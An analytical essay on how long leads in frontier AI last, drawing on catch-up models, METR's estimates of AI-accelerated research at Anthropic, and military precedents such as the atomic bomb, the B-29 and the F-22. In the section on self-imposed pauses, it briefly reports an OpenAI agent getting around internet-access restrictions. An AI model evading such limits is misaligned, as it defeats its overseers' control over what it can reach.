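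A leader that is overtaken during a pause could still win the race. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader then restarts with three years of extra compute and still reaches the end of the scale first, because the follower no longer benefits from diffusion and moves slowly on its own. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive in that scenario only if the follower used it before the leader restarted.

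### If the leader only slowed down

Most proposals would slow the frontier rather than stop it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. Amodei and Sacks both treat the follower's speed as fixed. If much of that speed comes from the leader, slowing the leader would also slow the follower.

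In Gan's model, a leader never loses its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In the main scenario, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute, compared with the 50 percent it normally uses for capability research. Against a follower with a sixteenth of its compute, the leader would need about 3 percent. These shares are low because the model assumes diminishing returns, so the leader's last units of research compute are the least productive. But a leader that did only the minimum would end up with almost no gap, and almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

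ChinaTalk examines two milder policies. One would limit how much compute American companies may use or how far they may automate their research. The Institute for Progress estimates that each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk puts the lead at nine months, adding two months to the usual seven-month lag because American companies keep their best models in-house for longer. Two halvings, to a quarter of today's compute, would leave some of that lead, but a third would eliminate it. The follower would also have less to borrow as the gap narrowed, so the lead would shrink more slowly.

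The other policy lets companies keep building but requires them to test each new model for longer before releasing it. In the example used earlier to define catch-up time, the leader is at 100 points and the follower at 88, and both gain 2 points a month. The follower gains 0.4 of those points through its own work and the rest from the leader's released models. If the leader now waits six months before releasing anything new, the follower reaches about 96 by the end of the wait, about 4 points behind the best public model. But the leader has reached 112 in private, so the real gap has grown from 12 points to 16. If the leader always releases six months late, the follower eventually settles 12 points behind the released models, as before, and 24 points behind the real frontier.

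So a release delay could widen the real lead while making it seem to disappear. The leader's customers and armed forces would also have to wait for better models, unless they were given early access. The example assumes that followers learn only from released models. If they also learn from staff who change jobs or from stolen research, the real lead would grow more slowly.

None of this shows how large a lead a government would need to slow down safely. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how large it should be, and nobody had a clear answer. If people need an even larger lead to feel safe each time the lead grows, evidence that China depends on American progress may not change anyone's mind about pacing.

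### If the follower changed course

These calculations all assume that the follower's own research grows smoothly whatever the leader does, but a government could decide to spend far more. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that a country's compute is spread over many companies and uses, and that the amount in a single project matters more than the national total. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, but DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China pooled its chips in one project, it could move several rows down Gan's second table without buying more.

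The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in November 2024 that a sudden American success might provoke China into racing. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces the thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a visit to China, Gwern wrote that the country was not racing and had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and that its leaders thought they could catch up a few years later, then deploy the technology more cheaply than the Americans.

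Gwern then asked what the United States would do if it raced and won. He argued that China would know human-level AI was possible and roughly how to build it, its leaders would declare an emergency, and it would have its own within about a year. He listed ways the United States might use that year, from hacking Chinese projects to simply enjoying faster growth, and doubted that supporters of a race had chosen any of them.

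Other readers thought Gwern had misrepresented his source. One forum user posted a transcript in which Hsu described national plans to build data centres and make the chips for them, and a "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind. Hsu himself later wrote that government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier of AI. R1 appeared two months after Gwern's thread, which also suggests that China was less relaxed than he thought.

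Gwern's argument assumes only that China could increase its effort, not that it has been idle. A pause in America would probably not prompt that increase, since it would give Chinese leaders less to fear and less to copy, but an American breakthrough might. The leader would then have helped the follower both by showing what was possible and by giving it a reason to spend whatever it took.

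## Whether AI research done by AI widens the lead

A breakthrough can also help the leader make the next one. An AI company can use its best model to write research code, run experiments and check results for months before any rival has a model as good. If this speeds up its research, a lead of the same few months represents more and more progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's version of the argument, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

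### What happens when the leader speeds up

Suppose capability is measured in months of progress at the old pace. The leader is at 4, the follower is at 0, and each gains 1 a month. The leader then finishes a model that doubles its research speed, so it gains 2 a month. An unaided follower still gains 1, so the lead grows by 1 each month. After a year the lead is 16 instead of 4.

The follower probably won't stay unaided for that long. After four months it reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and it then has its own equally useful research model. By then the gap is 8, and it stays there because both sides now gain 2 a month. The last column of the table shows a follower that speeds up by only half, perhaps because it has fewer chips to run the model on.

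| Months since the leader doubled its speed | Gap if the follower never speeds up | Gap if it doubles its speed after 4 months | Gap if it speeds up by half after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Calendar lag at month 12 | 8 months | 4 months | 6 months |

A follower that doubles its speed four months after the leader did ends up twice as far behind in capability but still four months behind in time. If both doubled their speed again, four months apart, the capability gap would double again and the lag would still be four months. The lag grows only when a follower gets less out of a given level of capability than the leader did.

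In the first four months, all three followers have a lag of four months, even the one that will never speed up. Each is still passing through levels that the leader reached before it sped up, so release dates would not yet show which kind each follower was.

The gap also depends on whether and when the leader sells its research model. If the leader sells it after two months of private use, the follower can use it without having to build one, and the gap stops growing at 6 months. If the leader never sells it, the follower has to wait until it has built its own.

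### How fast Anthropic is moving

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to go public in November 2026 and so had a reason to make its progress look fast. It was also asking the industry to slow down, which gave it a reason to make the acceleration look alarming.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research in February and 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The share is a poor guide to how much faster research went. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and left the rest of the work unchanged, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps people with much of the rest.

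Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

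The closest outside look came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not be surprising.

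The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic could be pulling away from other developers, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't show how fast other companies' unreleased models were improving.

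METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone makes Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, and an unaided follower would fall behind by about 0.7 months of progress every month.

The models behind this result are mostly unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 as newer models entered the data, and METR later arrived at 1.9.

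Anthropic employees report much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers little weight because respondents answered quickly and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other 45 percent, the whole would go about twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one such bottleneck, which is that people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

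Other estimates vary and measure different things. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he concluded that its researchers' effective output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

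Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions make METR's conclusions hard to check. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy part of the speed-up if they knew how it worked. If Anthropic is right, that part of its advantage would last only while the methods stayed secret.

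### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A company whose research has doubled in speed once is in a different position from one whose speed keeps rising because each model helps to build a better one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would continue to accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham works at METR, which also supported the project. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

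(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so they set the return at 1. Algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

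Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that they were about four times as productive with a recent model, which works out to a compounded gain of 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably below 9 percent, although it seems to be rising.

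At 9 percent, each extra point brings about 0.6 of a point through better algorithms, which brings another 0.3, and so on, for a total of a little over two points. The loop would eventually more than double the effect of an outside advantage, such as more chips, so a leader with more compute could pull further ahead even though the loop would not sustain itself.

The 12-fold gain in the newer report probably doesn't reach the threshold either. Spread over the same 16 points, it would be about 17 percent a point, but that assumes the latest internal model is no better than Opus 4.8. The model almost certainly scores at least 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would put the gain below 15 percent a point.

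The calculation is more sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

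A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would widen the leader's advantage in capability, but it would not by itself put followers further behind in time. A follower with the same chips, staff and methods would reach the same level a few months later and begin its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could still become large differences in power.

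### What limits the widening

AI may help with only some parts of the research. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training takes 55 percent as much compute as before, and even if that process comes to need no compute at all, training still takes half as much. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress on the improved part is fast at first and then counts for less and less. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so the leader might pull far ahead in coding and mathematics while its lead in other work barely changed.

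METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and is not confident in the conclusion.

Compute limits the leader but could limit the follower more. Testing ideas takes chips, so if researchers and experiments can't replace each other, a thousand extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far one can replace the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive. A follower with a tenth of the compute can run fewer copies of the same model and test fewer of their ideas. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this effect was noticeable at most, but that it could widen the gap within a few years even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Better algorithms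 may also help large training runs more than small ones. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier's scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

A follower can use published and commercial models as research assistants without having built them. It can therefore get some of the speed-up with a delay no longer than the lag of open models, so the unaided follower in the table is unrealistic. The leader may keep some of its best tools private, though, and apparently does so with the newest ones.

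Leaders can also slow themselves down, as they did in 2026 for safety reasons. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access in September, OpenAI said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

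A pause shrinks a fast leader's lead more than a slow one's. Once both sides in the example gain 2 a month, stopping for a month cuts the leader's lead from 8 to 6, a loss of 2 instead of 1 at the old pace. A pause in tool use both delays better models and stops existing ones from doing research. But the pauses of 2026 were partial and short. METR found Anthropic moving at twice its old pace in October, a few weeks after Anthropic's own pause and Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

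Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory alone only changes who leads, so the company wants an agreement that other companies and countries can verify. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Without an agreement, a leader has less reason to pause if it believes that a small lead will grow.

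### What would show a lead widening by itself

A growing gap is not enough to show that AI research gives the leader a lasting advantage, since the gap also grows when the follower is about to speed up by just as much. The lag would have to keep growing after the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

The figures for Anthropic can be used to estimate roughly how much the gap would widen. Suppose a leader is 7 ECI points ahead, as closed models were through October 2025, and speeds up 1.9-fold from the usual 15 points a year. If a follower six months behind speeds up by the same amount six months later, the gap would grow to about 14 points and then stop growing. If it grew well past 14, the follower would be getting less out of its models than the leader had. Epoch AI still measured a gap of only 8 points in early 2026, so the public models of that period showed almost none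 of this widening. Any such test would also have to include unreleased models.

Researchers could also compare how long the leader and the follower take to climb between the same two scores on the index. If the leader took six months and the follower took nine, the follower would be falling behind in time as well as in capability. But losing access to chips or to the leader's outputs would produce the same pattern in a Chinese laboratory. American followers with plenty of chips are a better test, because export controls don't affect them. If they also fell steadily further behind, the leader's own AI would be a more likely cause.

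The cause of the leader's progress would also matter. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in staff or compute. The clearest evidence would be a company whose progress kept accelerating while neither was growing. Nobody has seen this yet, because the leading companies keep adding both. The next best evidence would be internal records of how much compute goes to experiments and to AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures.

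Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. If the leader's models reach the top score on a test before the follower's do, the measured gap will shrink as the follower's scores rise, even if the real gap is growing.

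## What military and cyber leads have bought

Past contests are easier to judge than the one in AI because we know how they ended. For each, we can see how long the leader stayed ahead, how its rival caught up and what the leader had gained by then. Military cases are especially useful because the rivals were governments rather than companies.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949. For a little over four years, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon yet built.

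Soviet scientists closed the gap with a stolen design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a replica. Soviet physicists had an idea for a lighter, more powerful bomb, but the officials in charge wanted one that had already worked. The physicists tested their own design in 1951.

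Producing plutonium for the bomb took the Soviet Union longer than designing it. Plutonium comes from reactors, and reactors need many tons of uranium, which the Soviet Union was short of in 1945. Its first production reactor started up only in June 1948. Historians usually estimate that spying saved one or two years, so the American monopoly might otherwise have lasted five or six. American officials had expected it to last even longer. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

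The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war that same week contributed. After that, the United States gained little from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In February 1948, communists took power in Czechoslovakia.

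The Berlin blockade was the most direct test of the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city. President Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry atomic weapons. American and British aircraft supplied West Berlin for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Soviet forces never tried to shoot the transports down. Fear of the bomb may explain that, but so may fear of any war with the United States.

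The nuclear monopoly was hard to use partly because the arsenal was so small. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Using the bombs to stop the Soviet programme would have meant starting another world war. In the terms used earlier, the monthly advantage was small, and the United States never tried for the lasting gain.

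The first Soviet test ended the monopoly but not the American lead. At the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs, and the Soviet Union probably had about five. Someone who believes that a lead in AI could be decisive could fairly reply that 50 bombs on propeller aircraft are a poor comparison for superintelligence. The case shows that a country can hold a large lead for four years without using it to stop its rival, but not what would have happened if the United States had tried.

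### Copying the B-29

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber as well as the atomic bomb. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third as a reference.

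Even with the finished aircraft in front of them, the engineers had to solve many problems again. American makers had specified the aluminium skin in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric sizes, so the engineers had to choose a new thickness for each part without making the aircraft too heavy or too weak. They used a Soviet engine, and Soviet factories had gained some of the absorptive capacity they needed by building American Wright engines under licence since the 1930s.

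The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. The Americans had needed about 32 months from the army's request for a new bomber in early 1940 to the B-29's first flight in September 1942. The copy took about 70 percent as long as the original, the same as Mansfield's average for industrial products. The percentage would be higher if the American time were counted from the order for prototypes later in 1940.

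Tupolev's copy of the B-29, the Tu-4, was four years and eight months behind Boeing's original. By the time it entered service in 1949, the American air force was already flying the much larger B-36, and jet fighters were making bombers like the B-29 obsolete. But the Tu-4 was the first Soviet bomber that could reach American cities, at least on a one-way flight, and in 1951 one dropped the first Soviet atomic bomb delivered by air.

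### Lags in other races

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the years in which different countries acquired strategically important technologies. The table below gives his dates for the two superpowers.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
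| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | About a year |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Bostrom's dates are only years, so the lags in weeks and months come from the dates of the tests and launches themselves.

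Some of these lags depend on what counts as the same capability, as they do in AI. Alan Shepard flew in space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin, but Gagarin orbited the Earth, and no American did that until ten months after his flight. The Soviet fusion bomb of 1953 was a simpler design than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable bomb until 1955. With missiles, even who led depends on the measure. The Soviet Union was first to fly one over intercontinental range, in 1957, but the United States was first to have them ready for use.

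A lag of four to nine months in AI is therefore short for a military technology, but not unusually so. Bostrom asked whether such lags are long or short compared with the time AI would need to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If that took weeks, a leader a few months ahead would probably finish before anyone else began, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. None of the six technologies in the table sped up its own development, so the table can show how long leads usually last but not whether a lead in AI would behave the same way.

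### How Germany answered the Dreadnought

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the growing complexity of weapons explains why some rivals caught up quickly while others struggled for decades. They think copying weapons was fairly easy before the First World War and has become much harder since. They compare Germany's response to a British battleship with China's response to an American fighter.

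Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. It was faster and better armoured than earlier battleships, and its all-big-gun design gave it the firepower of two or three of them, which made every existing fleet obsolete. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. Its navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on outdated designs until late 1905, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, had obstructed research on the turbines that gave *Dreadnought* its speed.

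Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. German firms were building their own modern turbines by 1910 or 1911. Krupp's six-inch armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of the older British plate, and Germany's chemical industry supplied better propellants. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

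Gilli and Gilli give two reasons for the speed. The skills and equipment needed were general, so a country with good steelworks and chemical plants could use them to build warships. The know-how was also simple enough for engineers to see how something worked and write it down.

Britain still kept its advantage at sea because it had the shipyards and money to build more ships. The German navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year and the law of 1908 for four, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). But when the war began, Britain had 20 completed dreadnoughts to Germany's 13, according to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*, and by Jutland it had 28. The technical lead lasted a few years at most, and it also hurt Britain, which had the largest fleet of older battleships for the new design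 to make obsolete.

### Why stolen plans did not produce an F-22

The F-22, which entered US service in 2005, was also far ahead of its rivals. It is hard to see on radar, can fly faster than sound without afterburners, and combines data from many sensors to find an enemy first. China had many more ways to learn about it than Germany had with British ships. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth aircraft. China also obtained the remains of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, recruited former Western engineers, and bought engines and radars abroad to study.

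China commissioned its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior because its sides and rear were easier to detect and its engines were too weak for sustained supersonic flight. China had spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, yet one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. At a 2018 air show, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines.

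China also saved little time or money. The F-22 took about 20 years from the start of the project to service, and so did the J-20. Estimates put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million each and the F-22 at about $143 million, which makes the copy 16 to 30 percent cheaper. (Gilli and Gilli give 14 to 20 percent, which doesn't match those prices.)

Their explanation begins with the number of parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Suppose each part independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flaw serious enough to ground the aircraft. An aircraft with 500 parts then has a 99.5 percent chance of having no such flaw, while one with 300,000 parts has only a 5 percent chance. To be as dependable as the simpler aircraft, the complex one needs parts that are 600 times less likely to have a flaw.

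Parts also have to work together. There are about 125,000 possible pairs among 500 parts, and 45 billion among 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds more interactions, and the F-22 has about 1.7 million lines of it, compared with 1,000 in a 1958 fighter. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar.

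Much of the knowledge needed to build advanced weapons exists only in people's experience, which economists call tacit knowledge. It is spread across whole teams, so hiring or kidnapping one engineer gives a rival only a fragment. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. Mauro Gilli points out in Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out production methods or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider.

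Even the original maker can lose the knowledge needed to produce a weapon. The United States took about ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads that it had last made in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and most of the staff had left. In 2017 the air force estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

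A country may also have the plans for a technology but lack the machines to build it. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general law, and some of the evidence on the J-20 comes from anonymous sources. China has also continued the program since 2019, and by most outside estimates it now has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s, although the United States also has hundreds of F-35s. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that copying is held back by law as well as by complexity. Export controls and intellectual property rules keep technology from countries that could otherwise use it, and governments sign treaties against proliferation because technical difficulty alone isn't enough to prevent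 it.

The theory also works better for fighters than for simpler weapons. Chinese anti-ship missiles cost around a million dollars or less and threaten an aircraft carrier that costs more than $13 billion. When Gady asked about them, Mauro Gilli agreed that countermeasures are often much cheaper than the systems they attack, but said China was building carriers and fighters anyway, so it must not think missiles were enough. In the same interview he said that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away. Russia and Ukraine have since used cheap drones in enormous numbers, because a simple weapon that often fails can still be worth building if it is cheap enough.

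### Battleship or stealth fighter

The four-to-nine-month lag suggests that AI models are like the battleship. Much of the knowledge behind them is also easy to write down. Laboratories publish papers, developers share code, and engineers who change employers can quickly explain a method.

A slightly flawed copy of an AI model is also more useful than a slightly flawed copy of a fighter. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), in which the Gillis answer their critics, notes that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A coding model that fails at a tenth of its tasks can still earn its developer a lot of money if someone checks its work.

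AI models are easier to copy than battleships in two respects. A thief who takes a model's parameters has the finished product and can run it the same day on suitable hardware, but someone who steals a battleship's plans still has to build the ship. Customers also see some of a model's abilities each time they use it, which makes distillation possible, whereas facing a battleship in combat did not teach an enemy how to build one.

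But the most advanced chips, like the fighter, are hard to copy. Making them takes thousands of precise steps, equipment that only a few companies make, and years of experience. Chinese manufacturers face much the same difficulty with these chips that Gilli and Gilli describe for engines. A follower can buy or rent foreign chips instead, which Soviet engineers could not easily do with propellers, but export controls make that harder.

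Training a model falls between the two, because followers have to find unpublished settings by experiment. If training came to involve many more stages that all had to work together, copying might become harder, as it did with aircraft. So far the lags don't show copying getting harder.

When a military puts a model into a weapon or a command system, the model has to work with sensors, communications, existing software and the people who use it, and an error may kill someone. Gilli and Gilli expected that military use of AI would require large investments and a long process of trial and error. If they are right, a rival that matches the model in six months may still need years to build a comparable system around it.

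### The Pentagon's edge

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that the American military's advantage depends on having better models than its adversaries. He writes that its newest systems for combining intelligence and finding targets run on commercial models, which Chinese companies distil so fast that the advantage disappears before the military has finished installing the models. He cites a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard, but the earlier comparison of scores and lags showed that such figures are a poor measure of the real distance between models.

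Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, wants the Pentagon to place staff inside AI companies to spot important new abilities early. When they found one, the government would pay the company to delay public release while the military used the model. An executive order already provides for up to 30 days of early federal access. Elbaum would extend this to months, and he expects the companies would have their next model ready by the time adversaries had copied the previous one.

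A delay like this helps only if the military can use the time. In the earlier example of slow military approval, Chinese forces had a model in service three months before American forces did. A 30-day head start for the Americans would narrow that gap to two months. A five-month head start would put the Americans two months ahead. Cutting the approval time from 12 months to seven would have the same effect without costing the companies any sales.

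Elbaum concedes that access to the best models is necessary but not enough, because the military also has to integrate, test and deploy them. This weakens his claim that near-parity in models removes the Pentagon's edge. If two militaries have nearly the same model, the one that connects it better to its sensors and weapons has the advantage, and Gilli and Gilli give reasons to think this kind of advantage is hard to copy. Elbaum's other proposals depend on the same kind of advantage. He wants the military to tune its models with fresh data from the field and to build automatic tests that catch errors after each update. An adversary couldn't get the field data by querying a commercial model.

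Near-parity does matter for tasks the model does mostly by itself, with little other equipment. The best example is finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software first. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers.

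The programme, Project Glasswing, was an attempt to turn a short lead into a lasting benefit. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, but a rival that catches up can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed.

Anthropic widened access over the following months, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). In October it split access into three levels, for defenders, authorised testers and a small group working on systems such as power grids, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the most open level.

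Not everyone accepted that the lead was large. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch a publicity success and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He may be partly right, since Anthropic itself says that many public models can already find large numbers of them. The gap was much wider when Anthropic tested whether models could turn 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that the test removed some of the browser's defences and that nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it. But a real lead in attack skills is also supported by the British institute's tests, in which Mythos Preview was among the models behind the jump in April.

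### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had already named this kind of head start an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the limited time between when people know what criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and when models with that ability become widely available.

Toner starts by distinguishing the frontier from a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any particular level keeps falling. If that cost falls by 70 percent a year, the rate Abiri cites, a capability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost $30 million in a year, $9 million in two and less than $3 million in three. A government might limit who can build the best models, but permanently keeping everyone from reaching a fixed level would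 require more and more surveillance and work less and less well. Toner compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough.

She therefore recommends using the delay to prepare. For cyberattacks, that could mean building the best models into defensive software, training the companies that run power and water systems, and planning for recovery. Some of this needs no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had similarly argued for adaptation as a complement to restrictions on the models themselves.

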